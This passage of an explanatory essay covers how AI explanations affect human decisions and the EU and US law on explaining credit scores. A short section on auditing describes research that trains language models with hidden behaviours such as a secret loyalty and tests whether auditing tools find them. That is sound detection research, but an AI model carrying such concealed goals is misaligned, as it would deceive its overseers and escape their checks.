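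The best evidence that explanations help comes from a study of specialists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans, and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked alone. GPT-4 gave the others either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

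Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to doctors judging better whether the AI was right, but their figures on how often doctors followed the AI complicate that explanation.

| Followed the AI's diagnosis when | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step |
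|---|---|---|---|
| diagnosis and explanation were right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| diagnosis was right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| diagnosis and explanation were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Doctors given step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as doctors given a diagnosis with no explanation. Both groups did much better than doctors given the list, who followed its top suggestion 80% of the time when it was wrong. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning behind it was wrong, doctors given step-by-step reasoning still followed the diagnosis 94% of the time, which doesn't suggest that they checked the reasoning closely.

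Part of the overall gain probably came from the AI, which diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right. It disappeared when they looked only at cases the AI got right in every format or wrong in every format, though this also removed many of the cases in which advice could make a difference. The study is good evidence that the form of an explanation matters to experts, but weaker evidence that explanations help them catch errors.

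Experts seem to resist bad explanations better than other people do. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 lay people and primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. Wrong answers without an explanation lowered it by 14.6%.

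The doctors were much harder to mislead, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not make them more accurate. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. With explanations, their confidence corresponded better to whether they were right, which could be useful in a hospital where doctors refer the cases they are unsure about to a specialist.

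Expertise may matter less than whether the explanation adds something the reader lacks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses earlier experiments on two tasks. Explanations reliably helped people detect deception, where they added information that people couldn't easily get on their own. They added little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, which most people can do by reading it. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what they are missing. Mushroom picking, which few people know much about, may be another case where explanations help. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues at a public art festival, in which explanations improved people's choices.

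An explanation can give the reader a reason for suspicion without showing whether the suspicion is correct. Baum and colleagues expected Herbert to become wary when he saw that the system relied on April's college and postcode. A study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, described in Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, found a similar reaction. People overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender than when they highlighted task-relevant factors. But those overrides were no more accurate, and the explanations could not show participants which recommendations bias had affected.

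*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a better outcome from an experiment on parole decisions, in which fairness explanations made the decisions fairer. The researchers simulated both the AI's recommendations and the explanations so they could control how biased each recommendation was. They acknowledge that this limits how far the result applies to real systems, whose developers rarely know the bias so exactly.

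### Judging first

Changing when people see an AI's output is easier than changing their expertise. Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that make people think before they accept advice, and found that these can reduce overreliance. One such feature requires people to make a decision before they see the AI's answer. The *Nature Medicine* study supports this approach, since people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming their own view, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

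Judging first may also change how people read explanations. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and paid more attention to the explanation when the suggestion surprised them. A loan officer who had tentatively decided to approve an application would have a reason to study the explanation of a low score, but if she had decided to refuse it, she would probably skip the explanation and miss any error she shared with the model.

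There is also some evidence against this approach. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped little afterwards. The two findings are compatible, because people who have already made a judgment may reject more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. This is the reverse of the invented case of 100 decisions. A bank would catch more of the model's errors but lose some of the benefit of its good advice. It would also need to give officers enough time to reach a first judgment, which would be hard if they have only a few minutes per file.

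### Auditors instead of end users

An auditor has more time and training than a loan officer, and can study a model's behaviour across thousands of cases instead of ruling on one. Mechanistic traces also seem most likely to help auditors, because few end users could read them.

Researchers test auditing tools with "auditing games", in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty, and see whether an auditor finds it. Because they know what the hidden behaviour is, they can tell whether a tool helps to find real faults or only produces plausible stories. In *AuditBench* (2026), the auditors were AI agents rather than people. Tools that examined the inside of a model did worse than the best tools that used only its inputs and outputs.

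The internal tools raised the agents' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but hardly changed it on another group, which had been trained differently. On the hardest models, the agents did worse with 9 of the 12 tools tested, counting both types, than with no special tool. Barez and colleagues likewise report that activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's internal activity, have not clearly helped agents that investigate models.

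These results don't settle how useful the tools would be in practice. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers plant the behaviours through narrow training, that results vary with how they do it, and that nobody knows whether the gains carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A bias that a credit model picked up from lending data might be easier or harder to find than a planted loyalty.

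AI agents may also use a trace differently from human auditors, though they share some of the same weaknesses. When Park and colleagues tested AI models on the flawed reasoning from their study, the models also caught contradictions and inventions far more reliably than omissions. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had a language model act as the judge in five tasks, with and without written explanations of another system's predictions. The explanations never improved the model's accuracy, but they raised its confidence, as did text with no useful content. The explanations also made the model worse at flagging predictions that were unreliable because the data were unlike the system's training data.

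Researchers have made traces easier for people to understand but have less often tested whether this helps them catch errors. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents simplified mechanistic analyses, but its user study collected only subjective ratings. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turns long written reasoning into interactive diagrams. Its 18 participants understood the model's strategy better, and with less effort, than when they read the raw text. Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument implies that reducing the effort should make people more willing to check. But the experiment measured comprehension, and an auditor could understand a model's strategy without noticing that one of its steps was wrong.

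## The right to an explanation in European law

In the European Union, a refused loan applicant can sometimes demand an explanation. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The leading disputes over it concern credit scores.

### Two provisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023), read the article as a general ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by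 EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

Whether a loan refusal is based "solely" on automated processing depends on what the loan officer does. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and not a token review. A refusal would therefore still fall under Article 22 if the officer confirms every score, but probably not if the officer studies the file and sometimes overrules the model. This gives banks a legal reason to have a person review the score before a refusal, and an officer with little real control could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

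Article 15(1)(h) contains the right to an explanation. It lets a person ask a "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use her data, whether it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. If it does, the controller must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her the likely consequences. This is a duty of answerability, so it applies whether or not anyone did something wrong.

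### A score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. It groups people with similar characteristics and predicts how likely each person is to pay, based on the group's past behaviour. Companies use these scores to decide whether to offer people contracts.

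A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase the parts she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the elements of the calculation and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. In 2018 she complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse. It rejected her complaint in 2020, and she then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden.

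Banks referred rejected customers to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA referred them back to the banks. Both had a point, since SCHUFA had not refused the loans and the banks did not know how it had calculated the scores. Hubrig (2026) calls this pattern organised irresponsibility in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org.

The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU for guidance, and on 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and noted the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. They also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided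 nothing, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

So SCHUFA could have to answer for its scores, although no trace had shown its part in the refusal. The CJEU ruled without seeing the weights that SCHUFA had withheld. They would not have helped, because even a complete trace of the scoring model ends at the score, and the dispute was about what banks did next. The court relied mainly on the banks' behaviour, and otherwise on the purpose of the regulation. It first decided who would have to answer, and the applicant's claim to something like a trace followed from that.

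The CJEU also made no finding that SCHUFA's scoring of OQ was flawed. But its ruling put the scoring itself at legal risk, because automated decisions are unlawful unless an exception applies. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one.

The same reasoning might not apply to the developer in the refused loan example. SCHUFA calculates scores from people's data and sends them to lenders, whereas the bank in the example bought a model and runs it on its own applicants. The duty to explain would therefore probably fall on the bank. The developer never handled the applicant's data, so it might have no duty to her under the GDPR.

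Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), regards the 2023 ruling as a considerable gain for consumers. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a German court ruled in OQ's favour only later, around seven years after her original complaint.

### An explanation that contradicted the decision

The next case was the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not enable her to understand her score. The agency supplied nothing more. The Vienna city authorities, who were responsible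 for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so on the ground that the agency had already met its obligation.

The explanation also appeared to be wrong. According to the Vienna court that later took up the case, the information CK received, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. This is a plain case of unfaithful explanation, and CK could notice it only because the explanation was so favourable. If the agency had told her that equal weighting produced a poor score, she would have had little reason to doubt it.

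In February 2025 the CJEU held that people in her position have a right to an explanation. The agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It cannot refuse because the calculation is complicated, nor can it just hand over a mathematical formula or a detailed list of every computational step, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. If the Vienna court confirmed that the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had reached the real one.

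The word "actually" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful, and the requirement that it be intelligible rules out most raw traces. An attribution graph of a credit model would be much closer to the list of steps that the judges rejected than to an explanation CK could use. A company might still need such a graph to check that its plain-language explanation was true.

The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that an explanation could tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and it can differ from a feature attribution. In the earlier example of Shapley values, the postcode's share of the lost points was 25, but a typical postcode would have raised the applicant's score by 30. The Court had the second kind of number in mind. It is probably more useful to the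 applicant, although she can't easily move house to get a loan.

CK cannot use either number to check whether the agency is telling the truth. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value the agency assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The CJEU did not adopt these disclosures as a minimum.

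The CJEU's ruling on trade secrets partly fills the gap. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled this out. A company that claims secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The person may therefore get only a readable summary, but a judge with an expert's help could compare it with the detailed record.

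Dun & Bradstreet had to provide the explanation, not the operator that turned CK away. The ruling came more than five years after the Austrian court first found that the company owed her a proper explanation. Later cases may move faster. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling in another case and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

### Proving that the score mattered

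An applicant has a right to an explanation of a score that decided her case, but she may not know whether the score decided it. For a time, German courts required her to prove that it had. OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), a preliminary order from the higher regional court in Nuremberg, held that she must prove there was an unlawful automated decision. The scoring agency did not have to help, because it knew no more than she did about how its customers made their decisions. Three weeks later, OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) similarly held that a claim against automated scoring fails unless the claimant can point to a decision that rested mainly on the score.

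The claimants in these cases lacked a log of the bank's decision. A trace of SCHUFA's model, however detailed, could not have shown whether the bank relied on the score or refused the loan for its own reasons.

The issue reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, in four parallel cases. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, explains that SCHUFA had already sent the claimants their stored data and tables of the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months, with the estimated probability that they would pay and the default risk it associated with each type of data. They also wanted to know how the scoring method worked and wanted SCHUFA to reimburse their legal costs. Dresden's higher regional court had ruled in October 2025 that SCHUFA must reveal much more.

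On 21 October 2026 the BGH set aside the parts of those judgments that had gone against SCHUFA. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported the same day that the Dresden court would have to rehear all four cases. SCHUFA celebrated the result, but the written reasons are less favourable to it than the headlines were.

*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data about a person, and how it weighed those ratings against each other, if the score really decided whether a business would deal with her. The types include past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, the length of her credit history and, in some circumstances, her address. The loan applicant could therefore learn how much her address had counted against her compared with her record of paying bills.

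SCHUFA can no longer refuse to explain a score simply by calling its method a business secret. As recently as April 2025, LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) described SCHUFA's weights as secret under a BGH ruling from 2014. The public knew only generalities, for example that payment defaults and frequent moves lower a score.

The BGH also made the score's influence easier to prove, and it named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. As Hubrig describes the new rule, if SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company turns the person down shortly afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason. The person doesn't have to obtain the bank's internal memos. The presumption is a rough substitute for a log of the bank's decision, but it is less accurate because some banks will have refused for other reasons. SCHUFA can presumably try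 to show this.

The Dresden court must still examine each score separately to see whether it determined any outcome, and the claimants must rewrite two parts of their requests that the BGH found too vague. The BGH also doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. It is hard to argue that a lender relied on this score if no lender sees it.

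The disputed letters date from 2023, and SCHUFA introduced a new scoring method in March 2026, so it will need adequate records of the old method to explain those scores faithfully. Even a complete explanation would describe a model that SCHUFA has replaced. It could help the claimants understand an old refusal, but it might not help them much in judging their chances with the next lender.

Hubrig's main objection is that a person can examine the scoring method only after she has been refused a loan or a flat because of it. In her view, the right should let citizens question such systems in advance, but instead it only helps them limit the damage afterwards. Austrian law is similarly restrictive. In VwGH (2026), decided in June, Austria's supreme administrative court confirmed that the right to an explanation exists only where there is an automated decision under Article 22, although a score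 that plays a decisive part in someone else's decision is enough.

The objection is fair for individuals. But someone who sees only her own file would struggle to discover a pattern, such as a penalty for a whole district, even if she could request an explanation at any time. Data protection authorities have the power to demand all the information they need from a company, and they don't have to wait until somebody is refused a loan. However, they may not have enough staff to use that power on scoring models.

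### Duties on the bank and the deployer

Two newer laws send applicants to the organisation that uses the score for an explanation, rather than to the scoring company, as the SCHUFA ruling did. SmarterArticles' blog essay *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) compares the wording of these laws with the GDPR's.

| Provision | Who must explain | When |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes the automated decision, including an agency whose score the lender draws strongly on | The decision is based solely on automated processing |
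| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | Automated processing is involved in assessing creditworthiness |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | A decision with serious effects is based on the output of a listed high-risk system |

The Consumer Credit Directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026. An applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, for human intervention, and for a review of both the assessment and the decision. She keeps these rights even if a loan officer took part, because automated processing only has to be "involved". A bank that buys its scores from an agency will need enough information from the agency to answer her, so it has a reason to require that information in the contract.

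Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers hiring and insurance as well as credit. It entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A deployer that fully accounts for the model's inputs may still not have explained its role, because the role of a score also depends on who set the cut-off and on whether the officer could overrule it.

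Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the bank gave its officer a few minutes per file and no power to reject a score, these rules would make it harder to blame her personally for the refusal. They do not guarantee better decisions. In the experiments described earlier, warning people about errors sometimes made them check more but didn't reliably improve their choices.

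Under the AI Act, both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing Article 14 and the other requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest.

The Commission also proposed changing the GDPR's rules on automated decisions that month. PPC Land reported that the changes would alter those rules fundamentally but still needed legislators' approval. In October 2026, Rijo still described the original Article 22 as current law. The United Kingdom, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already replaced its Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, it has generally allowed significant automated decisions with safeguards, and has applied stricter rules to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

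Rijo links Article 22 to an €825 million fine against the ride-hailing company Uber in 2026. One of his examples of an automated decision is fraud software deactivating a driver. The company using the software also makes the final decision, so it can't refer the driver to another decision-maker, as SCHUFA referred OQ to the lender. An authority may not need to trace the model, because Article 22 depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved, and records of what the staff did could show that nobody was. But fines go to the state, so the driver would have to claim compensation separately.

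### Explanations and corrected decisions

None of these credit cases shows an explanation leading a company to reverse a refusal or compensate the person it had refused. The claimants mostly weren't asking for either. OQ wanted information and the erasure of data, CK wanted to enforce an order for information, and the four German claimants wanted information and their legal costs. The CJEU treats an explanation as a way to help people contest a decision, since they need to understand it first, but after years of litigation these claimants were still mostly arguing over the explanation itself.

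The GDPR provides for compensation, but German cases on it have dealt with questions other than explanation. In BGH's *Haftung bei Verstoß gegen die Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2025), a mobile phone customer sought compensation because the provider had passed personal data to SCHUFA. BGH's *Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2025) concerned an unlawful negative report to SCHUFA and what the person affected must show to establish non-material damage, meaning harm other than financial loss. Both disputes were about sending data that should not have been sent. A log of who sent what, and when, is good evidence of that, and nobody has to understand the scoring model to use it.

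An applicant seeking compensation for a bad score would have a harder task, because she would need to show that the agency broke the law and that this caused her loss. An explanation might help her show that the agency broke the law. To show that this caused her loss, she would probably have to show that the lender would have accepted her if the agency had scored her lawfully. The BGH's presumption, as Hubrig describes it, establishes only that the score led to the refusal.

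Some researchers doubt that technical explanations can help much even with the first step. According to SmarterArticles, three researchers in Germany showed in 2026 that, for mathematical reasons, a person cannot use the most popular methods to learn whether the decision about her was wrong. A legal scholar in Poland called technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber systematically reviewed research meant to connect the law with explainable AI and found that most of it fails to do so.

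Shapley values only divide up the change in an applicant's score, so they contain no information about whether she would have repaid the loan. Two people with identical records would receive identical scores and explanations, even if one would have repaid and the other would have defaulted. A counterfactual has the same limit, because it shows what would have changed the result but not what the result should have been. Even a perfect mechanistic trace would have this limit, since it describes only how the model reached its output.

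This criticism is right about predictions, but a decision can be wrong in other ways. If the explanation shows that a bill recorded as unpaid lowered her score, and she has a receipt for it, she can ask the agency to correct its data. She has to recognize the mistake herself, but the explanation shows her which of the facts she knows are relevant.

An explanation can also reveal that a company broke a rule about inputs. The German law at issue in OQ's case barred companies from using a score based only on address data. If the calculation used any address data, the company had to tell the person beforehand and document the notice. A feature attribution could expose a score based only on a postcode. In the worked example, however, income also lowered the score, so the score would have met the first requirement. Checking the second would require the bank's files, because a trace of the model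 does not record whether the bank notified the person.

If a lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid the loan, but her data are correct and her score broke no rule, an explanation gives her little except a reason to ask for a review, which the Consumer Credit Directive now entitles her to. The value of that review will depend on whether the reviewer has the time to look at her circumstances and the authority to disagree with the score.

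## Explanations of credit decisions in the United States

In the United States, a bank that refuses someone a loan has to give reasons, whether a model, a loan officer or both made the decision. An applicant therefore doesn't have to prove that a score decided her case, which German claimants had to do for a time. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which sets out how lenders must comply. The letter giving the reasons is called an adverse-action notice.

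### What the notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, set out the requirements in a circular on complex algorithms, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). Lenders must send a notice when they refuse an application, close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a credit limit. They can either give the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to get them.

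The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A bank can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official interpretations, a commentary published with the regulation, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the bank must say so, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

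This rule requires the explanation to be faithful, much as the CJEU did for Dun & Bradstreet, but it requires less detail. The bank doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may be enough to list "length of credit history" without saying how long a history she would have needed.

If a bank used a credit score in refusing an applicant, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries). The bank can't use that list in place of its own reasons, because the list explains only why the score was low, and the bank may have refused the applicant for another reason.

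### From a score to reason codes

Lenders usually produce the notice automatically, using reason codes, which are short standard phrases linked to the model's inputs. The software calculates how much each input, or group of related inputs, lowered the applicant's score compared with some reference group. It then prints the phrases for the few that lowered the score most. On a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor, this calculation takes only subtraction. For a machine-learning model, the lender can use a feature attribution in place of the points.

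As with Shapley values, the choice of reference group can change the explanation. The official interpretations accept more than one method and describe two. The lender can compare the applicant with people whose total score was at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants.

Suppose a bank's scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 100, and an applicant scores 45.

| Factor | Her points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall, first method | Shortfall, second method |
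|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 20 | 32 | 50 | 12 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 40 | 37 | 25 | 22 |
| Postcode | 10 | 32 | 28 | 22 | 18 |

If the bank prints two reasons, the first method gives credit history and postcode, and the second gives debt and credit history. Both methods are accepted, and both lists contain only factors that the scorecard used, but an applicant who received the second list would not learn that her postcode had counted against her.

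A more detailed trace would not show which list is better, because both methods use the same facts about how the scorecard works but compare her with different people. The first comparison seems more useful for finding out what kept her from passing. A bank that would rather not print "postcode" has an obvious motive to choose the second, and an outsider would need the whole table to notice that choice.

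Turning a factor into a phrase can also lose information. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the sample form attached to Regulation B lists 23 reasons and leaves space for one more. A model that uses hundreds of inputs will often rely on something that isn't on the list. The CFPB told lenders in a second circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), not to use the checklist when it doesn't give the real reasons. For example, if a model rejected someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

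### The lender answers for the model

In the 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give accurate reasons for refusing credit. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. The duty to give accurate reasons also holds when the lender relies on another company's automated underwriting system, as Bankers' Compliance Consulting's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular* points out.

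Under these rules, the bank that refused the loan would therefore have to give the applicant its reasons, but the software company would not. Even if the company supplied a full trace, the bank could not do what German banks did with SCHUFA and send her to the company for an answer.

This is close to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view that someone can be at fault for deciding to use an opaque system. But the duty, like the European right, concerns answerability, and an honest notice doesn't show that the refusal was fair.

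The circular also warns that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that the lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

### Both circulars withdrawn

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. It gave three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025): it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require, and it did not consider reliance on non-binding guidance a reason to keep that guidance. The agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said that it would not enforce or rely on the documents during its review. On its website, it has archived the text of the 2023 circular but still displays the 2022 one in full.

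The notice contains no criticism of the reasoning in either circular. NCLC (2025), an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, stresses that the statute, Regulation B and the official interpretations did not change. The centre advocates for consumers, so it has an interest in reading the withdrawal narrowly, but it seems right here. The requirements for specific and accurate reasons come from the regulation and its interpretations, which the 2022 circular mostly quotes. The circular added an explicit statement that opacity is no excuse. A court would now have to reach that conclusion for itself, which shouldn't be hard, since the duty applies to credit decisions regardless of the technology.

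The larger change is in who is likely to enforce the rules. The CFPB pointed to other federal regulators and the states as enforcers, since they share much of its authority. Applicants can also sue a lender under the ECOA for their actual losses and, in an individual case, up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Proving a loss may be difficult if the lender's only mistake was in the letter.

### A narrower ban on discrimination

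The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026, but not its rules on notices. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency published the new rule on 22 April, after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July. It ends liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral-looking practice unjustifiably harms a protected group, regardless of intent. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes the other two changes, which narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

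This affects what an applicant can do with a trace. Suppose the notice gives her postcode as a reason, and statistics show that the model's use of postcodes excludes creditworthy people from one ethnic group. Under the old regulation, that could have supported a claim of disparate impact. According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB now holds that the ECOA does not cover unintentional effects. She would therefore need evidence, such as emails or design records, that someone at the bank meant to exclude the group.

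The new position may not last. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The attorneys general of 14 states, including New York and California, maintain in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable and that a federal agency cannot rewrite a law passed by Congress. A bank that operates nationally would be unwise to stop testing for disparate impact.

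### The Apple Card investigation

One of the best-known disputes over a credit algorithm began in November 2019, when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter about the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs. The card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. He wrote that customer service staff could not explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said something similar had happened to him and his wife.

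The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its report in March 2021. The department examined underwriting data for nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, along with the bank's policies and records, and found no unlawful discrimination against women, either deliberate or through disparate impact. For the customers who had complained, the bank could identify the factors that had determined their credit limits, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Spouses who share their finances can still have quite different credit histories, particularly if one is only an authorised user of the other's card.

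The department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which it thought had damaged trust in the decisions, but it imposed no fine.

Inspection changed what the bank was to blame for. Many people had suspected sexism, but the evidence suggested that the bank had instead failed to explain its decisions. The department mainly needed the inputs, the policies and a statistical comparison of outcomes across many applicants, and none of the evidence was a mechanistic trace. The reasons for one woman's low limit could not have ruled out discrimination, because each might have been accurate even if the model treated women worse overall.

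Someone who receives a card with a lower limit than she hoped for has not been refused credit. The bank may therefore not owe her an adverse-action notice, so good notices might not have prevented the dispute.

### False reasons, and who paid for them

In November 2023, the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million for discriminating against Armenian Americans who applied for store-branded credit cards. The agency found that employees associated applicants whose surnames ended in "-ian" or "-yan" with fraud and so singled them out, especially around Glendale, California. Employees gave rejected applicants false reasons for the rejection, and supervisors told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines. The total included a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million for the applicants.

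People wrote those false reasons, so a perfect trace of Citibank's scoring software could have missed the discrimination. It might have helped the bank by showing that nothing in the model depended on surnames. The useful records were those of what the staff did, and the supervisors had tried to keep such records to a minimum.

In a more recent case, which did involve a model, the student lender Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested for such effects. She also alleged that it gave applicants inaccurate reasons for rejecting them.

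The lender paid in both cases, as one would expect given that the duty to explain falls on lenders. Neither payment was for bad explanations alone, so it is hard to say how much a lender would pay for a false notice if it hadn't also discriminated. Cases about false notices alone are probably rare, partly because plausible false reasons are hard to detect.

### Proxies and Colorado's new rules

A notice can also be accurate without revealing possible discrimination. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a November warning from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for characteristics such as race. An applicant whose notice correctly lists "employment history" still can't tell whether the model used it as a sign of steady income or as a proxy for her ethnicity.

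An applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its records. As PYMNTS notes, a lender that relied on a consumer report must identify the company that supplied it. The applicant then knows where to dispute an error, but even an accurate rent record can act as a proxy for a protected trait.

Colorado's new law on automated decisions applies from 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader one that never came into force, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. A complete list of data avoids the problem of choosing the principal reasons, but it doesn't show which items mattered, so an applicant may need both the list and the federal notice to know which error is worth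 disputing.

Colorado's Department of Law has adopted detailed rules. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on 2 December that the rules cover the management of existing loans as well as new applications, and specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

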